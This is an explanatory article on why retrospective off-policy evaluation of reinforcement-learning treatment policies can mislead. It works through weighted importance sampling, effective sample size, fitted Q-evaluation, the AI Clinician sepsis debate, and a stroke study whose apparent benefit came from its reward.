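# Finding the failures of learned treatment policies that retrospective validation misses

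## Learned treatment policies and the standard retrospective checks

A treatment policy is a rule that uses the information available about a patient to recommend a treatment, and does so repeatedly for as long as the illness lasts. Over the past decade, researchers have learned such rules from hospital records with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program looks for the decisions that produce the highest total of some numerical reward. They have tried it on fluids for sepsis, ventilator settings, chemotherapy and insulin. Learning by trial and error could harm patients, so almost all of the medical work uses *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from stored records of what clinicians did, without trying any treatments itself.

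The same restriction applies to testing. Before any trial in patients, the evidence about a learned policy usually comes from records of the same kind that were held back from training. These held-out records are a much weaker test for a treatment policy than for a program that reads X-rays, where they work well.

### Fluids and vasopressors every four hours

Sepsis is an infection that has begun to damage the organs. In intensive care, doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The right amounts are hard to find because excess fluid collects in the tissues and can harm organs, and because survival, the outcome that matters, may not be clear until long after the doses are given.

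*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets out this problem for 19,275 patients in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. It divides each stay into four-hour intervals. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces this convention to the AI Clinician, a sepsis system from 2018.

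The *state*, $s$, describes the patient at the moment of decision. Here it starts from 47 features, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, which researchers usually compress. The compression can substantially change the learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

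The *action*, $a$, is the treatment over the next interval. Fluids have five levels (none, and four quartiles of the doses doctors gave) and so do vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations. The policy doesn't control antibiotics or any other treatment. The choice of which treatments a policy controls can affect what it recommends. When the same group built a program that controlled only intubation, the program recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, and the excess disappeared once it also controlled fluids and vasopressors.

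The *reward*, $r$, is the number that the policy is trained to maximise. In this example it is zero until the last interval, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. The return is the total reward over a patient's course, $G=\sum_k \gamma^k r_k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 or slightly less. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A *policy*, $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A policy's *value* is the average return if clinicians followed it. The clinicians in the records followed an unwritten policy, the *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$, whose value is easy to calculate. In the Gottesman cohort, 21% of patients died and the average stay was 13 intervals, so with $\gamma=0.95$ the value of the behaviour policy was roughly $0.95^{13}\times(79-21)$, or 30.

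### Why held-out patients cannot score a policy

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each held-out film comes with a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the program's output, so researchers can count the program's errors.

For example, a septic patient might receive a litre of fluid and no vasopressor at hour 12 and die nine days later, while the learned policy recommends a vasopressor and little fluid for that hour. The record contains the outcome of the treatment the patient received. Even better record-keeping could not supply the outcome of the recommended treatment, because the patient never received it. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) explains that, for this reason, researchers cannot measure a new policy by averaging the returns they observe in a validation set.

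Evaluation is harder when treatment involves a sequence of decisions. If the patient had received the vasopressor, their blood pressure at hour 16 would probably have been different, and the policy's recommendation at that hour might have been too. Once the policy's recommendation differs from the treatment given, the states recorded afterwards belong to a course of illness that might never have occurred under the policy. Any retrospective score for the policy is therefore an estimate of something nobody observed. The methods for making that estimate are called off-policy evaluation (OPE). Many studies also report simpler checks.

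### Agreement and prediction error

The simplest check is how often the policy recommends what the clinicians did. High agreement shows that the policy is close to current practice, but not that it is better, since any improvement has to come from cases where the policy and the clinicians differ.

A more ambitious version plots mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. The plot often has a U shape, with the lowest mortality where the gap is zero, and authors have read this as a sign that following the policy saves lives. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plot for a policy that picked doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Both produced a U, and for vasopressors the three policies' plots were indistinguishable, so the shape is weak evidence that a policy works. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often,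 which is enough to raise the curve away from small doses. The policies also looked alike because most dose levels were so small compared with the largest doses that nearly every recommendation was close to zero on the plot's scale.

Another standard check is prediction error on held-out records. Many of these programs learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return expected after action $a$ in state $s$ if the policy takes over from there. The temporal-difference error is the difference between this prediction and the reward that followed plus the predicted value of the next state. Tang and Wiens trained 96 candidate policies in a simulated sepsis task, where they could calculate each policy's true value. They ranked the candidates by temporal-difference error, and also by the values that training had produced. Both rankings had a correlation below 0.3 with the true order. Training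 tends to inflate the value function, and a small error one interval ahead does not rule this out. The error is also calculated only for actions in the records, so it does not test recommendations that depart from practice.

### Weighted importance sampling

Some recorded patients happened to receive roughly what the policy would have recommended. Importance sampling gives those patients more weight and the others less. For patient $i$, with $T_i$ decisions, the weight is a product over the whole course:

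$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\rho_{i,t},\qquad \rho_{i,t}=\frac{\text{probability of the recorded dose under }\pi_e}{\text{probability of the recorded dose under }\pi_b}$$

Here $\pi_e$ is the policy under evaluation, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_e$ would give the recorded dose at patient $i$'s decision $t$, divided by the probability that clinicians gave it, both conditional on the patient's state at that point. If the policy would give the first recorded dose with probability 0.9 and clinicians gave it with probability 0.3, the first ratio is 3. If the probabilities at the next decision are 0.1 and 0.5, the second ratio is 0.2, and the weight after two decisions is $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

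Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each return by its weight and divides the total by the number of patients. It is unbiased if its assumptions hold, but a few huge weights can swamp it. In the sepsis data Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead:

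$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This accepts some bias in exchange for much less variance. It also hides trouble. A weighted average can never leave the range of the returns in the data, so a WIS estimate looks plausible even when it rests on almost nobody. The effective sample size (ESS) brings the problem back into view:

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

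A thousand patients with equal weights have an ESS of 1,000. If one of them has weight 1,000 and the rest have weight 1, the ESS is about 4.

Sun and Tang's results show how much the effective sample size (ESS) can change the reading of a good score. They used a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting in evaluation, so a policy's value is a survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.09. One learned policy scored 96.88 on a variant of WIS that normalises the weights separately at each step, which would mean avoiding nearly half the deaths, but its ESS was 2.19 from a test set of about 2,750 stays. Another policy, learned and tested on four-hour steps, had an ESS of about 162 and scored 94.92, with a 95% interval from 92.53 to 96.73 that includes the clinicians' value.

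The first policy fit a pattern across the candidates, in which WIS was close to 100 where ESS was small and fell as ESS rose. Anyone who picks the policy with the highest WIS score is therefore likely to pick one with very little evidence behind it. Sun and Tang required a minimum ESS before choosing a policy, but they had to set the cut-offs by hand because no standard exists.

### How long courses use up the data

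The difficulty comes from the product in the weight. For a deterministic policy, the numerator at each step is 1 if the clinician gave the recommended dose and 0 otherwise, so a single mismatch anywhere in the stay removes the patient from the estimate. If clinicians match the policy with probability 0.8 at every step, independently, then 33% of five-step courses match throughout, compared with 5.5% of 13-step courses and 1.2% of 20-step courses ($0.8^{20}\approx0.012$). A match probability of 0.8 is optimistic when there are 25 dose combinations to choose from.

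Gottesman and colleagues found that an average of only 25 of their 3,855 test patients had a weight above zero under the learned policy. (They call this count the effective sample size; ESS as the formula defines it can only be equal or smaller.) These patients' stays averaged 3.7 intervals, about 15 hours, against 13 intervals for the whole cohort. The estimate for a policy meant to guide days of treatment therefore came from patients who spent, on average, less than a day in intensive care. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, the closest a deterministic rule can come to current practice, left only 167 patients with a weight above zero.

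A common remedy is to soften the policy before scoring it. Tang and Wiens give the recommended action a probability of 0.99 and share the remaining 0.01 among the others. No weight is then zero, but with 25 actions each alternative gets only about 0.0004, so a patient whose treatment differs from the recommendation even once still has almost no weight. Sun and Tang mix the learned policy with the behaviour policy, which makes up a tenth of the mixture, so each mismatch divides the patient's weight by ten. This lets more patients contribute, but the resulting estimate is for the softened policy, which gets closer to the clinicians' own behaviour as the softening increases.

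### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids whole-course matching. It breaks the records into single transitions, each made of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state $s'$, and builds up a value function for the policy in rounds. Starting from $\hat Q_0=0$, round $h$ computes a target for every transition $j$ and then fits a regression to the targets:

$$y_j=r_j+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s'_j)\,\hat Q_{h-1}(s'_j,a')$$

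$$\hat Q_h=\arg\min_Q\sum_j\bigl(y_j-Q(s_j,a_j)\bigr)^2$$

When a course has ended, the future term is zero. In the sepsis example, the first round therefore captures only survival or death in the final interval. Each later round carries that information back one more interval, so it reaches the start of the longest course after about as many rounds as that course has steps. The estimate of the policy's value is the average of $\sum_a \pi_e(a\mid s)\hat Q(s,a)$ over patients' first states. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) uses the same recursion with $\gamma^{\Delta t}$ in place of $\gamma$, so that the discount accounts for varying time between decisions.

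FQE makes far better use of the data than WIS because a patient whose doctors departed from the policy at hour 8 can still contribute at hour 12. However, it relies heavily on the regression. The target includes the predicted value of the *recommended* next action, and where clinicians rarely took that action, the prediction is extrapolation. Its error then enters the targets of the next round. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which programs trained on a fixed set of records overestimated the return of state-action pairs absent from those records, even when an optimal policy had generated them.

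FQE also assumes that the state contains everything in the patient's history that helps predict what happens next. If the total fluid since admission matters but the state holds only the last dose, the recursion joins pieces of different patients' courses that do not belong together.

### Doubly robust estimators

Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches. They start from a fitted value function and use the recorded outcomes, suitably weighted, to correct it. In the form that Riachi and colleagues give, the estimate at step $t$ is

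$$V_{\mathrm{DR}}(s_t)=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\bigl(r_t+\gamma V_{\mathrm{DR}}(s_{t+1})-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\bigr)$$

where $\rho_t=\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)/\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the ratio for that one step. The bracket measures how much better or worse the patient did than $\hat Q$ predicted. If $\hat Q$ is right, the bracket averages out to zero and errors in the weights do little harm. If the weights are right, the correction removes the error in $\hat Q$. In theory, then, only one of the two models has to be correct.

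In medical data both are usually somewhat wrong. Gottesman and colleagues fitted a model of how patients' states change and used it to estimate the value of the learned policy. The estimate reached 70, although a value of about 50 would already mean that nobody in the cohort died. A weighted doubly robust estimator built on that model seemed to favour the learned policy over the clinicians. A version of weighted importance sampling that used no model gave wider error bars and no longer showed this advantage.

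Tang and Wiens compared the methods on their 96 simulated policies. A correlation of 1 would mean that the estimator ranked all the policies correctly.

| Method | What researchers must fit | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|---|
| FQE | A value function for each policy | 0.89 |
| WIS | The behaviour policy | 0.74 |
| Rollouts (patient courses generated by a fitted model) | How states change and what reward follows | 0.66 |
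| Weighted doubly robust, using FQE | The behaviour policy and a value function | 0.64 |
| Temporal-difference error, or values from training | Nothing more | Below 0.3 |

The combined estimator did worse than either of its parts. FQE's 0.89 is good, but the test conditions were favorable. There were 10,000 simulated patients for validation, and no relevant variable was missing from the data. Treatments were also chosen at random, which clinicians don't do, so every action was well represented. Ranking policies well is also a weaker result than estimating their values well. The rollouts put the policies in a reasonable order even though they gave almost every policy a value near zero.

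### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its predictions match observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of death should die. Researchers can check the calibration of a mortality model, a value function, or the estimated behaviour policy, $\pi_b$. The behaviour policy's calibration deserves more attention than it tends to get, because $\pi_b$ is in the denominator of every importance weight. An error that makes each ratio 10% too large multiplies the weight of a 20-step course by $1.1^{20}$, or about 6.7. Sun and Tang considered calibration when choosing their model of clinicians' behaviour, and they say there is no widely accepted way to judge such a model.

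A calibration check on held-out records compares mortality and value predictions with what happened to patients under the treatment they received. It does not show what would have happened under a different treatment.

### What has to be true for the estimates to hold

*Support* means that clinicians sometimes took the recommended action in similar patients. Where they did not, WIS has nothing to reweight and FQE extrapolates. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for some of the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which almost nobody had tried, could look better than treatments with known poor outcomes. A low ESS gives some warning of missing support but is less help with the other assumptions.

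The hardest assumption to defend is that there is no *unmeasured confounding*, meaning that nothing outside the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Consider 200 patients who look identical in the database. Doctors at the bedside can see that 100 of them are sicker. Of these, 40% will die, compared with 10% of the others. Suppose a drug has no effect, and doctors give it to 80 of the sicker patients and 20 of the others. Of the 100 patients on the drug, 34 die, compared with 16 of the 100 without it. The true death rate is 25% whether everyone gets the drug or nobody does, but an estimate from the records would give 16% for a policy of withholding it.

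That policy would pass every check in common use. The estimated behaviour policy is exactly right for the recorded state (one half), the ESS is a comfortable 100, FQE reproduces the observed averages, and the predictions of 34% and 16% are perfectly calibrated. A database ten times larger would give the same wrong answer with a narrower interval. As Gottesman and colleagues stress, no statistic calculated from the records can rule out this error; the argument against it has to rest on clinical knowledge of what doctors were reacting to and whether anyone recorded it. Agreement between several estimators cannot rule it out either. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) treats such agreement as a diagnostic, because the estimators share the assumptions most likely to fail.

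The models must also be correct in the senses already described. WIS needs a correct behaviour policy, FQE needs a correct value function, and a doubly robust estimate needs at least one of the two. The records must also match what happens at the bedside. Held-out patients usually come from the same hospital and years as the training patients, and their data are prepared the same way. If an entry records a drug order but the drug never reached the patient, the same kind of error appears in both the training and held-out data, so the test cannot catch it. Frost and colleagues count a faithful match between the training data and the place of use among the core assumptions of offline reinforcement learning. That place includes the clinicians who receive the recommendations. As Zhao notes, they may follow, change, delay or ignore a recommendation, so they partly determine the policy that patients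 experience.

Few studies have tested these assumptions against anything outside the records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Forty-five relied on retrospective evaluation alone. Two used a simulated environment for blood glucose control, and three ran a prospective trial in people: one on insulin for type 2 diabetes, one on deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and one on a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery.

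## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the high estimated value of giving no drugs

The AI Clinician, an early and much-disputed learned treatment policy, recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Using weighted importance sampling (WIS), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the value of its treatments was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. In one of their own comparisons, a policy of giving no drugs at all also seemed to outperform the clinicians, which cast doubt on the claim.

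### The 2018 system

Komorowski and colleagues developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database described above. They used four-fifths of the admissions for training and the rest to choose between candidate policies. They then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive-care units in a separate American database owned by Philips. Each record covered up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, in four-hour intervals, with 48 variables per interval.

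A clustering algorithm sorted the intervals into 750 patient states, and two more states represented discharge and death. The 25 dose combinations and the reward of +100 or −100 were the same as in the earlier sepsis example, and the discount factor was 0.99. Survival meant being alive at 90 days in MIMIC-III, but only leaving hospital alive in the Philips data, which did not record 90-day outcomes.

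To learn a policy, the program counted how often patients in state $s$ who received action $a$ moved to each state $s'$, and turned the counts into probabilities $T(s',s,a)$. It ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which kept the policy to treatments that clinicians had used with some frequency. It then applied *policy iteration*. Starting from a random policy, it calculated the value of every state under that policy from

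$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s',s,\pi(s))\,\bigl[R(s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

where $R(s')$ is the reward for reaching state $s'$. Next it switched each state to the action with the highest expected return, recalculated the values, and repeated the two steps until nothing changed. The result is the best possible policy for the table of counted transitions. It is the best policy for patients only if the 750 states capture whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others.

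Komorowski and colleagues did this 500 times with different samples and clusterings. They scored each policy with WIS on the held-out fifth of MIMIC-III, resampled the patients to get a 95% lower bound, and kept the policy with the highest lower bound. On the Philips data, its median estimated value was 84.5 (interquartile range 84.3 to 87.7), compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did, with patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time, compared with 17% in the records.

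### How good is 84.5?

The median estimate for the AI policy, 84.5, is suspiciously high. A full 72-hour record has 18 intervals, so a patient who survives has a return of $100\times0.99^{17}$, or 84.3, which is almost the same as the estimate. If most records ran to full length, the estimate implies that hardly anyone would have died under the AI policy, although 16.4% of patients in the cohort died in hospital.

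The clinicians' score suggests that most records ran to full length. A mortality of 16.4% gives an average return of 67.2 before discounting, and 56.9 is 85% of that, which corresponds to 17 or 18 intervals of discounting. According to the same paper, attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had all failed. It is much more likely that the estimate gave most of its weight to survivors than that better dosing of two old treatments would prevent nearly all deaths.

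Several of the paper's other checks could not have exposed this. Komorowski and colleagues plotted the returns of clinicians' treatments against 90-day mortality and took the close relationship as evidence of good calibration, but the plot covers only treatments that patients received. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's, but Gottesman and colleagues reproduced that pattern with random doses.

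In a sensitivity analysis, Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and estimated the clinicians' behaviour policy in 500 different ways. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for clinicians 66.4% of the time. In the other third of cases, an equally defensible clustering removed this clear separation. They also checked the effect of a flaw in the data, in which some laboratory results appeared before doctors could have seen them. Delaying the slow tests by four hours left the estimate at 85.1.

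### The no-drug policy

For comparison, the 2018 paper also plotted WIS estimates for a random policy and for a "zero-drug" policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 models. Fluids and vasopressors are standard care for septic patients with low blood pressure, so Jeter and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model or the scoring method.

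They attributed the high estimated value of giving no drugs to importance sampling. If a very sick patient gets appropriate treatment and dies anyway, the death lowers the clinicians' score. But importance sampling gives that patient almost no weight when evaluating a policy that would have recommended something else, so the death hardly affects that policy's score. In their view, a policy could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases. They added that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, so the data contained many people for whom doing nothing was a reasonable choice.

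Jeter and colleagues also tried to reproduce the system, without the original code. They used one-hour intervals and data from 5,366 MIMIC-III patients, all of whom had received both treatments. Mortality in this sicker group was 40%, which put the clinicians' value at about 15 to 20. The best learned policy had a value of 40, equivalent to a mortality of roughly 30%. Yet for one patient, their version recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period when the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg.

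Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, replied the next month in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They attributed the zero-drug policy's high estimated value to the way WIS evaluates it, which is to discard every patient who received a drug, leaving only the healthiest. They denied that this had also inflated the AI policy's score, because that policy recommends very different actions. If a bias towards untreated, healthy patients had driven the results, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

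### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Both sides agreed that WIS had scored the zero-drug policy on unusually healthy patients. Whether this is a defect depends on what the records contain, as a small example shows.

Of 1,000 patients, 500 have mild illness and 500 have severe illness. Clinicians treat 100 of the mild patients and 450 of the severe ones. Mild patients have a 95% chance of survival with or without treatment. Severe patients have a 60% chance with treatment and 30% without. With the clinicians' treatment choices, 760 patients survive, or 76%. If nobody received treatment, 475 mild and 150 severe patients would survive, or 62.5% of the total.

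Suppose first that the records do not include severity. Clinicians left 450 patients untreated, and the estimated probability of no treatment is 0.45 for everyone, so all 450 get the same weight. Among them, 380 of the 400 mild patients and 15 of the 50 severe patients survive. WIS therefore estimates survival under "never treat" at $395/450$, or 87.8%, well above the clinicians' 76%.

If severity is in the records, the behaviour policy differs between the groups. Clinicians leave a mild patient untreated with probability 0.8 and a severe patient with probability 0.1, so the weights are $1/0.8=1.25$ and $1/0.1=10$. The 50 severe patients now count for as much as the 400 mild ones:

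$$\hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}=\frac{1.25\times380+10\times15}{1.25\times400+10\times50}=\frac{625}{1000}=62.5\%$$

This answer is correct and comes from the same 450 patients, but it is less precise. The effective sample size (ESS) is $1000^2/(400\times1.25^2+50\times10^2)$, or about 178, and half of the estimate depends on 50 patients.

The same calculation for a policy of treating everyone completes the comparison:

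| Policy | True survival | WIS, severity unrecorded | WIS, severity recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 62.5% | 87.8% (ESS 450) | 62.5% (ESS 178) |
| Clinicians | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Always treat | 77.5% | 66.4% (ESS 550) | 77.5% (ESS 327) |

When severity is left out, weighted importance sampling (WIS) ranks the three policies in the reverse of their true order, and its effective sample size (ESS) is higher than when it ranks them correctly.

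Recording severity is not always enough. Suppose treatment involves three decisions, with the same probabilities each time and the same survival for people untreated throughout. About 256 mild patients would go untreated at all three decisions, but the expected number of severe patients is only 0.5. In about 61% of datasets this size, no severe patients would go untreated throughout, and WIS would then estimate survival at around 95%. The ESS would be about 256, which would look reassuring. The average weight across all 1,000 patients would be a better warning, because it should be close to 1 but would be about 0.5.

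If a single severe patient did go untreated throughout, that patient would have a weight of 1,000, twice that of all the mild patients combined. The estimate would be about 98% if the severe patient lived and 32% if the severe patient died.

### What the reply settles

The reply shows that the figure was not evidence for withholding drugs and that the AI Clinician was not in effect a zero-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues were also right that the attempted replication is little evidence about the original system, since it used a different cohort, different intervals and a different program. They objected to drawing conclusions from one patient, whose own doctors had tolerated a mean arterial pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, which suggests some circumstance that was missing from the data.

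But their explanation of the zero-drug policy's score is also a reason to doubt the AI policy's score. As the example shows, WIS can correct for the better health of untreated patients if the states separate mild from severe illness and enough severe patients went untreated. It did not do so for the zero-drug policy, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. The AI policy's score came from the same kind of states, the same estimates of clinicians' behaviour and the same estimator.

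The argument from the policy's actions doesn't remove this problem. The program chose its doses from the transition table, and WIS was used only afterwards, to score the 500 candidate policies and pick one. A policy could therefore recommend a lot of vasopressor while its score still came from relatively healthy patients, such as those who received a low dose early and would have recovered anyway. Jeter and colleagues blurred this distinction between choosing doses and scoring policies when they described importance sampling as a way of weighting actions during training. Their complaint about difficult cases also needs qualifying, because WIS drops both patients who survived a treatment the policy would not have chosen and patients who died from their illness despite such a treatment. Neither omission causes bias if comparable patients remain to represent them.

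As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. This shows some support for single decisions, though the action was rarer in the other 237 states. It provides little evidence about whole courses of treatment, which averaged 14 intervals in their data. Even if clinicians had chosen the recommended action half the time at every step, with each choice independent of the others, only about five of the 79,073 Philips admissions would match the policy for 14 intervals.

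The other was a simulation of 2.5 million patient courses, which they generated from the transition table under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average course length was almost right. The table therefore reproduces the outcomes of the treatment patients received. In the example above, a table built without severity would also reproduce the clinicians' 76% survival, but it would still give the wrong estimate for never treating.

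The reply doesn't give the ESS or the severity of the patients with the largest weights, which together would have addressed the dispute more directly. Formal methods can bound how far an unrecorded influence of a given strength would move such an estimate. Other researchers have since had clinicians review charts against the predictions of a replicated AI Clinician, and have tested the system for hazardous recommendations. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and they called for prospective testing in both of their papers.

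### An anomaly found before publication

Gottesman and colleagues had found the same result in May 2018, five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Gottesman's co-authors included Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper. Using MIMIC-III and 750 states, the group compared a learned policy, the clinicians, random treatment and no treatment. A version of WIS that weights each reward only by the decisions before it ranked no treatment first. They traced this ranking to the same selection of healthier, untreated patients.

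Their main practical advice was to check how the weights are distributed, and which patients receive them, before believing an estimate. They also advised considering only decisions with enough data behind them, favouring policies close to current practice, and asking clinicians to review the states and the reward as well as the finished policy. On this view, records can help identify the best of what doctors already do, but not a better treatment that nobody tried.

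In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (January 2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues turned the advice into three questions for readers of such studies. Did the program have access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many patients does the estimate really depend on? Will the policy behave as intended when someone uses it?

Sepsis records show why the first question is hard to answer. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control*, Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2021) trained a program that consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Doctors had given these patients vasopressors only about 40% of the time, and even less often in the last ten hours. The difference arises partly because families, after talking to the doctors, sometimes decide to stop extraordinary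 measures, and the training data did not record these decisions.

Omitting decisions to limit treatment biases estimates in the opposite direction from omitting severity. Dying patients stop receiving the drug, so withholding it looks dangerous. To guard against this, the AI Clinician study excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record and died within the following 24 hours. This rule misses patients whose treatment was limited but who never had a vasopressor.

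The third question bears on the reward, which Jeter and colleagues criticized for depending only on survival. They thought this had prevented the program from learning how vasopressors relate to blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments can improve short-term measurements while making survival worse. The guidelines also warn that a program rewarded only for reaching a blood pressure target might give harmful amounts of vasopressor. However, rewards at every step make individual decisions easier to evaluate.

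### Comparing learned policies with deliberately bad ones

The zero-drug policy's high estimated value was noticed only because Komorowski and colleagues had included the policy as a comparison. If a policy nobody would defend scores higher than the clinicians, the scoring is probably at fault. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *Position* that such comparisons should be routine, and ran more than 17,000 evaluations on MIMIC-III sepsis data, covering simple rules, a network trained to imitate clinicians, and four reinforcement learning methods.

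In one set of results, the reward at each step was the negative of a rescaled early-warning score, which measures how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, with a further −1 if the patient died. Returns are negative, so closer to zero is better. The clinicians' observed return was −4.39. The second column of estimates comes from repeating WIS on resampled patients.

| Policy | WIS | WIS with resampling | Doubly robust |
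|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |

With plain WIS, random dosing scores higher than the clinicians and two of the three reinforcement learning methods in the table. Resampling removes random dosing's advantage over the clinicians. The no-drug policy outscored the clinicians in 2018 but does not here, so that result depends on the reward and the other choices in the analysis. An evaluation that does not overrate the no-drug policy can still overrate another bad policy, such as random dosing.

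The doubly robust column has a more obvious problem. A policy that imitates clinicians should score near what the clinicians achieved, but its estimated value is −0.36, while the clinicians' observed value is −4.39. The same estimator ranks giving everyone maximum doses second. At least with this reward, it did not protect against the faults of WIS.

The deep Q-network did best on all three measures, but it agreed with clinicians least among the learned policies. On Luo and colleagues' agreement scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.06, compared with about 0.3 for the imitating network. Its high WIS score is probably based on very few patients, because doctors so rarely chose the treatments it recommended. Sun and Tang later found the same pattern across their candidates.

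### Sepsis evaluations in 2026

Newer learning methods have not solved the problem of vanishing weights. Lee et al. (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, used 500 held-out patients to evaluate treatment policies based on a large language model. The effective sample size (ESS) for their proposed policy was 1.9. They had limited how far any single step could raise or lower a weight, and the limit affected 47% of the steps, but one patient still carried about two-thirds of the total weight. For a more conventional learned policy, the ESS was 1.0, with nearly all the weight on one patient.

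For comparison, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites 10% of the cohort as a common minimum ESS, or 50 patients here. Lee et al. caution that the ESS of whole-course weights is not the sample size behind fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), which uses single transitions. That is correct, but it means WIS can offer almost no independent check on FQE's estimates for these policies.

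Different estimators still give different answers to even the basic question of whether to give intravenous treatment. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compares always giving it with never giving it in MIMIC-III, using a measure of organ failure on which lower is better. One estimator gives 66.29 for always and 67.15 for never, with 95% intervals that overlap almost entirely. A second estimator, designed for data in which some actions are hidden, gives 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals that do not overlap. The second result agrees better with clinical practice, but this cannot show that the estimator's assumptions about the hidden actions are right. The records also contain no true value to check either estimate against.

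## A stroke policy whose apparent benefit came from its reward

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) can still produce an estimate when weighted importance sampling (WIS) has almost no patients left. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (August 2026), by Kihun Rhee of the Korean medical-AI company JLK, concerns drugs that prevent further clots after an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. Under FQE, a learned policy had a statistically significant advantage over doctors, but the advantage disappeared when Rhee subtracted each patient's predicted outcome from the reward.

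Rhee calls the cause *reward-embedded confounding*. The reward carried information about how ill patients were on arrival, and the evaluation wrongly counted this as an effect of treatment. This explanation has a problem, because in theory the subtraction should have made no difference.

### The registry and the reward

The records come from 20 specialist hospitals in South Korea. The main cohort contains 44,894 patients who arrived after national guidelines changed in April 2018. The policy chooses among six combinations of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, once in the acute phase and again at discharge, using 421 patient features each time. Doctors gave 58.9% of patients two antiplatelet drugs, but gave only 2.5% an anticoagulant alone.

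Most of the reward depends on the modified Rankin Scale (mRS), which grades disability three months after the stroke from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard final reward was

$$r_T=-\frac{\mathrm{mRS}}{6}-0.3\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{death}]+0.1\cdot\mathbf 1[\mathrm{mRS}\le 1]$$

where each bracketed term counts as 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. A further reward at the first step reflected the change in stroke severity over 24 hours, though about 80% of records lacked that measurement and got a zero.

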